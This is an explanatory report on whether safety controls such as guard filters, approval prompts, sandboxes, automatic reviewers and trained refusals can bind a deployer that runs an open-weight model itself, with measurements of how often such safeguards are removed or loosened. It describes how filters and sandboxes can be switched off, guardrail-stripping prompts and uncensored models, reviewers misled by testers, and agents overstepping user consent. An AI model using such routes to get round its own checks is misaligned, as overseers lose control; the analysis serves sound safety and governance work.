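# Can any safety control survive when the deployer owns the model, the runtime and the wrapper?

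## What the deployer owns, and when a control binds

A large language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn input text into output text. The organisation that trains a model is its developer, and whoever runs it is its deployer. Most people use these models as a service, where the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls and answers requests over the internet. Some developers publish the weights instead, and anyone can download and run these open-weight models. The deployer of an open-weight model can own every part of the system, from the processors to the code that limits what the model may do.

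Developers add safeguards to stop their models from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. Some are trained into the weights, such as a tendency to decline certain requests. Others are outside the weights, such as filters that screen text, or a prompt that asks a person to approve a command before it runs. A developer that hosts its own model operates these safeguards, but a deployer with its own copy operates them instead and can change them. Researchers, chip designers and legislators have proposed controls that might still work in that case, and the proposals differ a great deal in how hard they would be for a deployer to remove.

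### The layers of an agent stack

An agent is a model connected to software that turns its outputs into actions, such as editing a file or sending a message. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, describes the cycle. The software around the model assembles a prompt from instructions, history and documents. The model produces text. The software then looks in that text for requests to use a tool, checks each request against its permission rules, carries out the permitted ones and adds the results to the next prompt. Liu's word for this software is "harness"; "wrapper" is a plainer one. The full agent stack has five layers:

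- Hardware: the processors and memory, usually graphics processing units (GPUs).
- Runtime: the software that loads the weights and computes outputs from them.
- Weights: the trained model itself.
- Wrapper: the standing instructions (the system prompt), filters, approval prompts, tool permissions and the sandbox, an isolated workspace that limits what the agent can touch.
- Tools: files, command lines, browsers, email and databases, some of which belong to other people.

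On this view, an approval prompt is code that sits between the model's request and the tool. Liu also argues that evaluators should test a model and its wrapper as a pair, because changing only the wrapper can change the result on the same task. If that is right, tests that a developer runs with its own filters in place are weak evidence about a system that someone else builds from the same weights.

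Who controls each layer depends on how the deployer gets the model. With a hosted service, the user controls little beyond the request. A mixed arrangement is common for coding agents, and *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Code as its example. The program runs on the user's machine with direct access to local files, while a model on Anthropic's side does all of the reasoning. In a fully local stack, no data has to leave the premises.

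| Layer | Hosted service | Agent program on the user's machine, hosted model | Fully local stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Host | User for the program, host for the model | Deployer |
| Runtime | Host | Host | Deployer |
| Weights | Host | Host | Deployer, as its own copy |
| Wrapper | Host | The developer writes it and the user's machine runs it; the host can keep further filters on its own side | Deployer |
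| Tools | Host, apart from accounts the user connects | User, apart from outside services | Deployer, apart from outside services |

The last row matters more than it may seem, because even a fully local agent usually calls at least one service that another party runs, such as the one that hosts a team's code.

Most well-known agent products are not fully local. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found that nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google host. The index selected agents for search volume, company size and public availability, so it is weak evidence about the agents people build for themselves.

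### A small firm with its own server

Suppose a software firm of fifteen people buys a server, downloads an open-weight coding model and installs an open-source agent program. The agent reads and edits the firm's code, runs the tests and sends finished changes to an outside code-hosting service. The model and the agent program both come with safeguards. The model's developer trained it to decline some requests, and its licence forbids certain uses. The agent program keeps the agent in a sandbox and asks before it runs a command. The firm has no bad intentions, but it will want to fine-tune the model (train it further) on its own code, and before long somebody will want the agent to work through the night, when nobody is there to approve its commands.

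The server is the expensive part. A cybersecurity director whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed said a frontier-capable model needs at least eight to sixteen GPUs, and some designs need seventy-two or more. A software engineer they also interviewed described models on consumer machines costing under five thousand dollars as "really not that smart". So a firm of this size can download the largest open-weight models but may well run a smaller one.

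A hosted model spares the firm from running a server, but a self-hosted one keeps the firm's code, and any customer data stored with it, from going to a third party. The stack also works without an internet connection. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists both benefits, along with easier adaptation to neglected languages and specialised work, and less dependence on a few providers. Outside researchers benefit too, since some kinds of safety research need direct access to the weights. A hosted provider can raise its prices, retire a model or close an account, whereas a copy on the firm's own disk keeps working. For the same reason, the developer cannot withdraw a dangerous model, which is a problem for anyone designing controls.

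### How far the local copy trails the frontier

Open-weight models are not poor substitutes for closed ones in late 2026, which makes the choice harder to dismiss. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

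Other measures give somewhat larger gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own capability index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be more accurate for unfamiliar work. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

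Even on a pessimistic estimate, a capability that developers offer only through a hosted service this winter will likely be downloadable within about a year. By running the model locally, the firm gives up some months of progress, and it may not notice the difference in much ordinary coding work.

### When a control binds

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists seven things a model's host can do: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, spot anomalous activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. A developer can do none of these to a copy that someone else has downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that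 the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

Losing those levers does not mean that every control fails. A control binds when removing it costs the deployer something it cannot cheaply replace, or when the removal needs another party's cooperation. Three questions settle most cases:

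1. Where does the check run?
2. What does the deployer lose by removing it?
3. Who else must cooperate?

The approval prompt runs on the firm's own server, so the firm can remove it without anyone else's agreement. The firm would lose some real protection against its own accidents, but it can decide to accept that loss. The prompt therefore does not bind the firm. Casper and colleagues reach the same conclusion about external filters, which they call trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model. The prompt can still be well worth having, since most firms would rather an agent did not delete their work.

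Suppose instead that the firm had used a hosted model, and that the provider screened requests on its own machines and suspended accounts that broke its rules. A suspended firm would lose the model, and only the provider could restore access. That control binds, but less tightly than it would have two years ago, because the firm can now replace the hosted model with an open-weight model a few months older.

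In the hardest case, the deployer can alter everything on its machines and wants the control gone. If the control is code or weights on those machines, the deployer can change it, and the only obstacle is the labour involved. It follows from the definition that a control can bind such a deployer in only three ways. What the deployer wants may not be on the machines at all, an outside party may act beforehand by withholding something the deployer needs, or an outside party may penalise the deployer afterwards for what it did.

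**The capability is absent.** If a model never learned how to do something, the deployer cannot simply switch that capability on. Tse and colleagues single out measures taken before training for this reason. The protection depends on how hard the capability is to restore, and a deployer may be able to train it in or give the model the missing documents. Tamper-resistant training, which tries to make safeguards hard to train away, has a similar aim. The capability is present, but recovering it should take nearly as many resources as building it. Casper and colleagues think such techniques can at best make removing the safeguards sufficiently onerous.

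**Another party withholds something the deployer needs.** This could be a hosted model, a software update, a cryptographic key or an account with an outside service. Another example is a chip that stops working without a fresh licence. The deployer owns the chip, but the maker holds the key that signs the licence. This works only if the deployer has no good substitute for what is withheld.

**Another party can impose a consequence afterwards.** A licensor can sue, a regulator can fine, and a customer can cancel. This requires that the other party finds out what the deployer did and can reach the deployer.

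### Which deployer, and what kind of protection

Deployers behave very differently from one another. A careless deployer installs the defaults and never looks at them again, so almost any safeguard that is on by default will hold, at least until it becomes a nuisance. A determined misuser wants harmful help and will spend time or money to get it.

The small firm, an ordinary customiser, is a less obvious case than the other two. It changes the stack for legitimate reasons and may break a safeguard without meaning to. Tse and colleagues point to research in which fine-tuning on benign, commonly used data eroded a model's safety training. The firm could therefore lose the model's refusals by teaching it the house coding style, without anyone deciding to remove them. But the firm has a name, a bank account and customers, so a licence term or a law is much easier to enforce against it than against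 an anonymous misuser abroad.

Skill is a separate matter from intent. Tse and colleagues sort actors into four levels:

- ordinary users who rely on ready-made software
- skilled developers with a single machine
- professional teams
- well-resourced actors whose money, data and computing power match a developer's

The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself releases open-weight models. Neither has an obvious motive to exaggerate the problem. Both stress that the levels interact, since a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

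This changes how to read the second of the three questions, because an unskilled misuser only has to find a copy from which somebody else has already removed the safeguard, and thousands of such copies exist. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, are slightly more hopeful about the least skilled and least motivated users. They note that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and that takedowns by hosting platforms are a significant barrier to casual malicious users. Motivated ones can still find a copy elsewhere.

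Controls also differ in how they affect a harmful act. A preventive control makes the act fail, a deterrent leaves it possible but not worth doing, and a detective control only lets somebody learn that it happened. Leaving knowledge out of the weights is an attempt at prevention, while licence terms and criminal law mostly deter. Deterrence depends on detection, because even a very large fine means little to a deployer that expects nobody to notice.

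Full ownership does the most damage to detection. When an agent program calls a hosted model, every reasoning step sends a request to a known address, and the provider can log it. Bollinger and colleagues find that a fully local agent leaves traces "close to zero" from the outside, with no billing relationship and no third party that can see what it is doing. Outsiders may still learn of it incidentally, through code it contributes to public projects or a report from someone affected by its actions. They focus on outside observers, but in a firm of fifteen people, an employee can complain, an auditor can ask for logs, and a customer can demand to see how the agent is set up. A person working alone faces none of these checks, which is one reason to expect legal and contractual controls to reach the firm far more often than the misuser.

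## Filters, approval prompts and sandboxes around the model

The wrapper holds most of the safeguards that the small firm would notice in daily use, and it is the layer the firm can change most easily. Suppose one of the firm's programmers asks the agent to fix a failing login test and send the result to the code-hosting service. In a fully equipped wrapper, that request passes through six parts, roughly in the order below, and the middle ones are repeated for each tool call.

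| Part | What it sees | What it decides | What enforces the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Nothing; it is text that the model reads with the request | Nothing; it describes how the model should behave | Only the model's own training |
| Input filter | The request, and sometimes text that tools bring back | Pass, block or refer to a person | Wrapper code that withholds the text from the model |
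| Permission check | The tool call that the model proposes | Allow, ask or deny | The agent program, which runs the tool or doesn't |
| Sandbox | Each attempt by a running command to reach a file or a network address | Whether the file or address is within bounds | The operating system |
| Output filter | The model's answer, and sometimes its reasoning | Show or block | Wrapper code between the model and the user |
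| Log | Whatever its owner chose to record | Nothing | Whoever reads it later |

### From the system prompt to the log

No code enforces the system prompt. According to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, a manual page for organisations that use Claude Code, an organisation can send standing instructions for the model to its employees' copies of the program. Employees don't have to approve these instructions, because they are only text for the model to read. If the organisation sends a command for the program itself to run, the employee sees a security warning first. An instruction never to delete files makes the model less likely to try, but a permission rule against deletion still applies if it does.

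The input filter is usually a guard model, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a test of chatbots on risky medical questions, describes the usual arrangement, in which the wrapper blocks any query the guard labels unsafe, returns a standard refusal, and passes all other queries to the model.

Guards are fairly good at judging chat. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on about 2,000 prompts in English and Chinese, along with the reasoning and answers that four models produced in reply. It measured performance by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a guard misses harmful text or flags harmless text. The best scores were 91 on prompts, 86 on final answers and 84 on reasoning, but the first version of Llama Guard, an early and influential guard, scored only 40 on prompts. Other AI models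 supplied most of the correct labels, so small differences between guards may not mean much.

Guards are much less reliable on the records that agents produce. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on formats that differed from their training data, such as logs of an agent's tool calls or a policy written by the user. Every public guard tested had an average gap of more than 30 points between its confidence and its accuracy on at least one such format. This matters because wrappers use that confidence to decide whether to block a case, pass it or send it to a person. The weakness looks fixable, because retraining a very small guard on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several formats, raised its F1 score by 45 points on average across three unfamiliar tests. Until somebody does the same for the guard it uses, the small firm should not assume that a good score on chat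 carries over to its coding agent.

Many permission rules match a command's wording and can miss the same action written differently, so Anthropic's manual recommends controlling network access with a sandbox rule.

A sandbox only has to check whether a file is inside the permitted folder, so it doesn't have to interpret anything. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe the default for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: it can read files, edit within a set folder and run local commands, but it cannot use the network. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within those limits. The firm's agent could fix the login test and run it without leaving the sandbox, and would need permission only to send the result out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe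 but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation.

Output filters use the same kind of guard model to check what the model writes. Some guards, such as *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), check only incoming requests, while Qwen3Guard has a version that checks an answer as the model produces it. A filter that checks only the final answer can miss harmful content in the model's reasoning. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that described ways to hide a banned item from airport security in its reasoning, then refused the request in its final answer.

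The log blocks nothing, and its value depends on what it records. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, the reference page for its Copilot coding assistant, describes how an organisation can send records of use to its own collector. By default, those records leave out users' names, their prompts and the full text of the agent's commands, though an administrator can choose to include them. There are good privacy reasons for that default, but the log might show an investigator little more than that an agent was active.

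### The model runs without the wrapper

All of this enforcement depends on code that passes text along or holds it back. On the firm's server, the runtime responds to any program that calls it. Its computation does not depend on a guard's verdict, so the model works just as well without a guard checking requests. The sandbox is harder for the agent to bypass because the operating system enforces it, but the firm also administers the operating system and can remove the sandbox.

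Removing a guard also saves money. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), current guards have between 1 and 9 billion parameters (individual weights) and need a GPU to respond at a usable speed. A firm with one server would rather use that GPU memory for the coding model. The second of the three questions is what the deployer loses by removing the check. Here, it loses protection against its own mistakes but gains a faster system with fewer interruptions.

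A hosted filter avoids this problem because customers can reach the model only through it. An outsider who receives an answer from a local copy needs proof from the hardware to tell whether a filter was running.

Casper and colleagues leave such filters out of their list of safeguards with distinct implications for open-weight models because they consider them trivial to disable. Tse and colleagues agree that anyone with the weights can disable or bypass them. Yet both groups want developers to keep releasing the filters, which Casper and colleagues say can be "very valuable". The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, an August 2025 post that Tse and colleagues follow closely, gives the fullest defence of this position. It argues that removable safeguards protect against accidents and against harmful use by unsophisticated people, and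 give other developers something to build into products.

None of these sources measures how much harm the safeguards prevent. Judging by the firm's case, the first reason seems the strongest, because a firm that doesn't want its files deleted has no motive to remove the safeguard that prevents it. The third is also plausible, since fifteen people are unlikely to train their own guard. The second needs a qualification, because filters can deter unskilled users only if the program those users install comes with a filter already switched on. A guard is a separate model from the one it protects, so a person who downloads only the main model gets no filter and needs no skill to do without one.

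### When the person at the keyboard does not control the settings

A wrapper can restrict someone who uses the agent but does not control its configuration. In June 2026, GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* announced that a company's administrators could stop its users from letting Copilot skip permission prompts. According to GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings*, an owner of the company's enterprise account writes the rule in a settings file. The Copilot programs on employees' machines fetch the file, check for changes about once an hour and give it precedence over the employee's own settings file. If several sources set this rule, the strictest value applies.

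By November 2026, GitHub had extended the system to let companies also block particular operations, make the sandbox mandatory, or require a fresh approval regardless of earlier ones.

This control binds an employee in a way the same prompt would not bind a sole user, because only the company can relax it, even though the check runs on the employee's machine. An employee who avoids it by giving up the company's Copilot licence also loses the hosted models that come with the licence. GitHub also keeps some power over the connection, because once a company adds sandbox rules, GitHub's service blocks older versions of the program that cannot apply them.

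Several parties could still change the arrangement:

- The owners of the enterprise account can edit the file.
- If the company delivers the rule through its device-management system, whoever runs that system can withdraw it.
- GitHub writes the program and operates the service, so it could change what the setting does.

Employees can't change the rule, but they may be able to work outside it. GitHub (2026) warns customers that "governance is only as strong as its least-covered surface". If a company distributes the settings only as a file, machines that never receive the file are unrestricted. Other agent programs are a second gap. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* explains that Claude and Codex agents inside its VS Code editor cannot enforce Copilot's managed rules, so the editor disables both by default wherever such rules apply. An administrator can re-enable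 them.

Anthropic describes its own equivalent for Claude Code more bluntly, as "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On a device that the organisation doesn't manage, a user can get round it without administrator rights. Anthropic recommends using settings that the operating system protects, on devices enrolled in a management system. Enforcement therefore depends largely on the organisation owning the laptop, and much less on the agent program.

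The small firm can copy this arrangement with a fully local stack. If one of its fifteen people administers the server and the others have ordinary accounts, the sandbox and the permission rules can bind the other fourteen. But the administrator can change both whenever the firm wants, so a regulator or a developer can't rely on them to constrain the firm itself.

### From approval prompts to automatic reviewers

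An approval prompt depends on the attention of the person who answers it. When Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, it reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove that nobody was reading the prompts. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, compared with 3% of permission requests, which suggests that they do think when the question seems worth it. Anthropic calls the loss of attention "approval fatigue". This fatigue also leads many users to loosen the prompts or switch them off.

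Anthropic tested this for the August post. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The overall refusal rate may be too low, because people in a practice environment have less to lose than programmers working on their own code and because Anthropic was testing its own product, but these caveats don't explain the decline over a session as easily.

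Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an automatic reviewer as an alternative. Edits inside the project folder and actions that only read files go ahead without review. For riskier actions, a classifier (a second model that returns a verdict) reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's own explanations, which might sway it towards a bad decision, or the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain planted instructions. A quick first stage leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision.

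| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff: harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped: dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out: dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number". With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to the action. A request to clean up a proposed code change, for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

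A miss rate of 17% would be poor for a careful human reviewer, and Anthropic says that such a reviewer may be worse off switching to auto mode. But few users seem to review that carefully. Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands in the August experiment. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the sessions, but it still supports the claim that a removable safeguard can prevent accidents.

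In April 2026, OpenAI also introduced an automatic reviewer for actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. In its snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 went beyond the sandbox, and each would have interrupted a person under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7, and only 3 of the denials ended with a question to the user. It caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped. OpenAI describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits did not change. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they caution against treating it as a guarantee.

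Both companies host the models behind these products, and Anthropic also hosts one of the checks. A probe on its servers scans web pages, files and command output for planted instructions before the agent's model reads them. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. The average success rate was 0.09% without it, so most of that resistance probably came from the models. Users can leave auto mode, but they cannot edit the probe because it runs on Anthropic's servers.

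A fully local stack can use the same technique. OpenAI has published its reviewer's code, and the firm could build something similar around an open-weight model. It might work less well, because Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at spotting risks and judging what the user intended. The reviewer would also have to share GPUs with the coding model. It could still stop many of the accidents that a tired programmer would approve. But the firm would control every part of it, and no provider would be able to notice if somebody switched it off.

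## How often safeguards are removed in practice

If the small firm's administrator switches off the automatic reviewer, nobody outside the firm will find out. Researchers can estimate how often this happens only from traces that some deployers leave in public, such as uploaded models, servers open to the internet, and settings files stored with their code. The counts exclude any deployer that publishes nothing and keeps its server behind a firewall.

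A deployer can end up without a working safeguard in three ways:

- Somebody removed it. The safeguard existed and a person took it out, for example by training a model until it stopped declining requests.
- Somebody loosened it. The safeguard is still there but a setting lets more through, as when a programmer tells the agent to stop asking before it deletes files.
- Nobody installed it. The agent program never had a sandbox, or its users never turned the sandbox on.

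Removing a safeguard and never having had one call for different remedies. Making removal harder doesn't help a deployer that never had the safeguard. A better default would, but it wouldn't stop a deployer determined to remove the safeguard.

### Removed from the wrapper

The closest thing to a measurement of wrapper removal is a scan of the internet for machines running Ollama, a free runtime for open-weight models. Ollama normally answers only programs on the same machine, but an operator can open it to outsiders, deliberately or by mistake. *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study by the security firm SentinelOne's research team, SentinelLABS, working with the internet-mapping company Censys, recorded 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. At least 201 of them used a standard prompt template written to remove the model's guardrails.

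The 201 hosts with guardrail-stripping prompts are 0.11% of the hosts scanned, or about one in 870. SentinelLABS calls 201 a lower bound because the researchers could read a prompt only if the host revealed it. The method also has gaps that the report does not quantify. Guard models and approval prompts usually belong to a separate program that calls the runtime, so a scan of the runtime can't show whether anyone removed them. An operator who downloads a model with its refusals already removed doesn't need a guardrail-stripping prompt, so the count would miss the operator's host.

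The total of 175,108 hosts accumulated over most of a year, so it doesn't show how many were online at one time. The scans recorded 36% of the hosts exactly once, while the 13% recorded more than a hundred times produced about three quarters of all observations. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) gives a sense of the number online at one time. It found about 10,600 public hosts in September 2025, of which 1,500 answered at least one of two test questions. If all 201 hosts with the stripped prompts belonged to SentinelLABS's persistent core of 23,000, the share there would be 0.9%. The visible share is therefore below 1% whether measured against all the hosts or only the core, but the true share could be many times higher.

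The sample is also biased, and it is hard to say in which direction. Every host in it belongs to an operator who changed a default that most deployers have good reason to leave alone. These operators may be more careless than average, or they may include more hobbyists who want to share a model with strangers. The sample excludes small firms that keep their servers behind a firewall.

Nearly half of the hosts in the scan advertised that their models could call tools, as an agent needs to. SentinelLABS considers tool access without a login the most severe risk it found, since a stranger could then direct the tools. That risk depends on who can use the machine, and it could exist even if all of the model's refusals were intact.

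### Loosened by configuration

Evidence on loosened safeguards is better, because agent programs store their permissions in files and many developers publish those files. If a Claude Code user keeps approving similar actions, the program offers to save a rule allowing them without asking again. The security vendor UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 of these permission files from public GitHub repositories and counted the permissions they granted.

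| What the agent may do without asking | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Search for files with a command that can also start other programs | 29.0% |
| Delete files | 22.2% |
| Exchange data with any web address, using a common download command | 21.3% |
| Send code changes to a shared repository | 19.7% |
| Run any Python program | 14.5% |
| Open a command shell | 2.6% |

About one file in five lets the agent delete files without a person checking first, and about as many let it publish code the same way. Only 1.1% of the files contained any rule that forbade an action. The program asks by default, so a user granted each permission in the table, presumably often by accepting the program's own suggestion. This fits the approval fatigue that Anthropic measured, and the small firm would probably loosen its own agent the same way, by adding one reasonable-looking rule at a time.

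There are several reasons to be careful with these figures. UpGuard sells security products and benefits if readers are alarmed. Developers usually keep these files out of shared repositories, so the sample consists of people who didn't bother to or saw no harm in publishing them. The files also don't show where the agent ran, and permission to delete anything is much more serious on a programmer's laptop than in a disposable container. A company's central settings could also have forbidden some of the actions these files allowed, and a count of personal files would miss those rules.

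The top row of the table may overstate the danger. UpGuard treated permission to use the file-search command as risky because the command can start other programs or delete what it finds. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) at first made the same assumption in *Scanning the Harness*, a study from the software company Red Hat. They then found in Claude Code's documentation that a general permission for this command does not cover those uses, and the program still asks for approval. They had to withdraw 62 findings that their scanner and a separate checking program had both got wrong. They consulted the documentation in September 2026, so the program may have behaved differently when UpGuard collected its files. The figures for deletion and publishing don't depend on this point.

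Kapner and colleagues also report much lower rates overall. They examined 3,171 public repositories, of which 2,660 were assembled agent setups and 511 were collections of reusable instructions. Among the setups, 2.5% had settings that let the agent run a very broad class of commands without asking. Files that describe reusable skills can grant similar permissions while the skill is in use, and 3.8% of setups had a broad grant of that kind. Together, the two kinds affected 6.2% of setups. The study's headline figure of 15.4% also includes setups that download an outside tool without pinning it to a specific version, which is a real weakness but does not loosen approvals.

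Most of the gap between Kapner and colleagues' 2.5% and UpGuard's figures probably comes from the studies' different denominators. UpGuard sampled files that exist to hold permissions, whereas only 533 of Kapner and colleagues' setups had any settings or hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments). Among those 533, the rate of broad grants was 12.6%, close to the 14.5% UpGuard found for a similar permission, running any Python program. The two samples are still very different, because Kapner and colleagues' sample favours repositories that advertise or distribute agent tools, whose authors may tidy up before publishing. Neither study observed an agent using the permissions. Kapner and colleagues say they measured declarations and don't know how many problems their scanner missed.

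Both studies also mostly concern agents that call a hosted model. A Claude Code user who has allowed every command is still covered by Anthropic's own checks, which the small firm's fully local agent would lack. UpGuard's files date from before Anthropic introduced its automatic reviewer in March 2026, which gives newer users less reason to write broad rules to avoid the prompts. The rates may have fallen since, but neither study tested this.

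### Never installed

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) looked for permission limits in 10,008 public repositories. Of these, 846 contained files that steer a coding agent, 6,145 files in total. A pattern-matching program found declared limits in 31 of those files, or 0.5%. By comparison, 33% of the files that control GitHub's automated build and test jobs declared what those jobs may do.

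The 0.5% is better read as a measure of how rarely teams write their own limits into shared files than as a measure of safety. Many agent files are plain-language instructions, and the agent program applies its own permission defaults whether or not the file mentions any. A repository with no declared limits may well belong to someone whose agent asks before every command. Madatha calls the result only indicative, because agent files have no standard way of stating permissions and a handful of errors would shift the figure noticeably. Madatha also built a product to manage these files and uses the study to motivate it.

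The same data provide stronger evidence that people often copy agent files. After an adjustment for official copies of the same project, about 10% of all configuration files were exact duplicates of files in independent repositories. Of the agent files, 58% had never changed since they were first saved. If a popular file lacks a limit, many of its copies will probably never gain one. Copying would spread a better file just as easily, which is a modest argument for improving defaults.

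For *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) read the code of 157 open-source agents to see whether they had safeguards. Each agent had at least 100 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity. In 148 of them, the model can run commands on the host machine. The table shows the controls that reviewers found in those 148 projects.

| Control | Projects with it | Projects without a visible one |
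|---|---|---|
| Approval or authorisation | 137 (93%) | 11 |
| Sandbox or other isolation | 103 (70%) | 45 |
| Permission rules | 98 (66%) | 50 |

Most of the popular agents ship with some form of approval, but close to a third of those that can run commands have no visible sandbox. The approval figure is generous because it counts ordinary access control, such as a secret token that protects a program's local interface, as well as prompts that ask a person to confirm an action. The reviewers recorded only whether a control was present and did not test whether it worked. A sandbox that users must switch on counts the same as one that is always on.

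Dai and colleagues also report two results that matter for the small firm, which would like its agent to work overnight. In 123 of the 157 projects, the reviewers identified an action that the program checks in ordinary interactive use but that the agent might also reach another way, such as through an automatic or unattended mode. Dai and colleagues describe these as situations to investigate and did not confirm that any is a flaw. Although 95 projects had some security tests, only 8 of the 157 (5.1%) had tests that use hostile text to try to steer the agent. A firm that picks a popular agent program will probably get an approval prompt with it, but it can't assume that anybody has tried to defeat that prompt.

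These studies of configuration and code all provide very little evidence about how many deployers use an agent to hurt somebody else. Approval prompts, sandboxes and permission rules mainly protect a deployer from its own agent, or from an outsider who hijacks the agent, so a criminal might sensibly keep the sandbox on. None of the types of control that Dai and colleagues tabulated screens requests for harmful content. High rates of loosened or missing controls are therefore evidence about accidents and break-ins.

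### Removed from the weights

Removal is easiest to count when it happens in the weights, because many of the people who do it publish the result and advertise it in the name. Most of them use Hugging Face, a company that hosts the main public collection of AI models. Several groups have searched that collection:

- NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported how many models Hugging Face listed as altered by one popular method.
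- Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk by an MIT researcher who studies safeguards, gave the result of searching for either of two common labels.
- Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), the most detailed published study of these models' downloads and behaviour, used a longer list of words and removed models that do not generate text.
- 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) combined keyword searches with the full output of known producers, then had an AI model classify each result.

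| Source | Date of the count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NPR | May 2026 | Over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024 |
| Casper | November 2025 | About 7,000 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 repositories |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 12,360 repositories |

The counts differ because they come from different searches, so the first two rows don't show that numbers fell between November and May. Sokhansanj's list of words includes "roleplay", which must catch some models whose makers weren't particularly interested in removing safeguards. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of criminal uses, trained a model on a small set of known examples to find others like them. It identified about 11,000, according to 10a Labs.

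All of these totals overstate how often somebody removed a safeguard. Of the 12,360 repositories that 10a Labs found, only 3,471 were original altered models. Another 8,164 were compressed copies of models that others had already altered, and the rest were merged models and training datasets. NPR's figure probably includes many copies too. At least 1,055 accounts published these models, most of them only one each, but three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. Compression lets a model run on ordinary consumer hardware, so a few volunteers produce many of the versions that casual users can run.

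The 8,608 models in Sokhansanj's sample are equal to about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models that Hugging Face hosted in September 2025. The share among language models must be higher, since the 2 million include image generators, speech recognisers and other kinds of model. People downloaded the models in the sample 43.1 million times in all, compared with 38.4 million times for a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Removing safeguards is a niche activity by that comparison, although 43 million downloads is not negligible.

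Hugging Face's download count can overstate the number of users, because it records a new download each time someone sets up another machine or rents another cloud server. It can also understate that number, because it omits copies passed between users or downloaded from other sites, and Hugging Face had no figure for about a tenth of the repositories.

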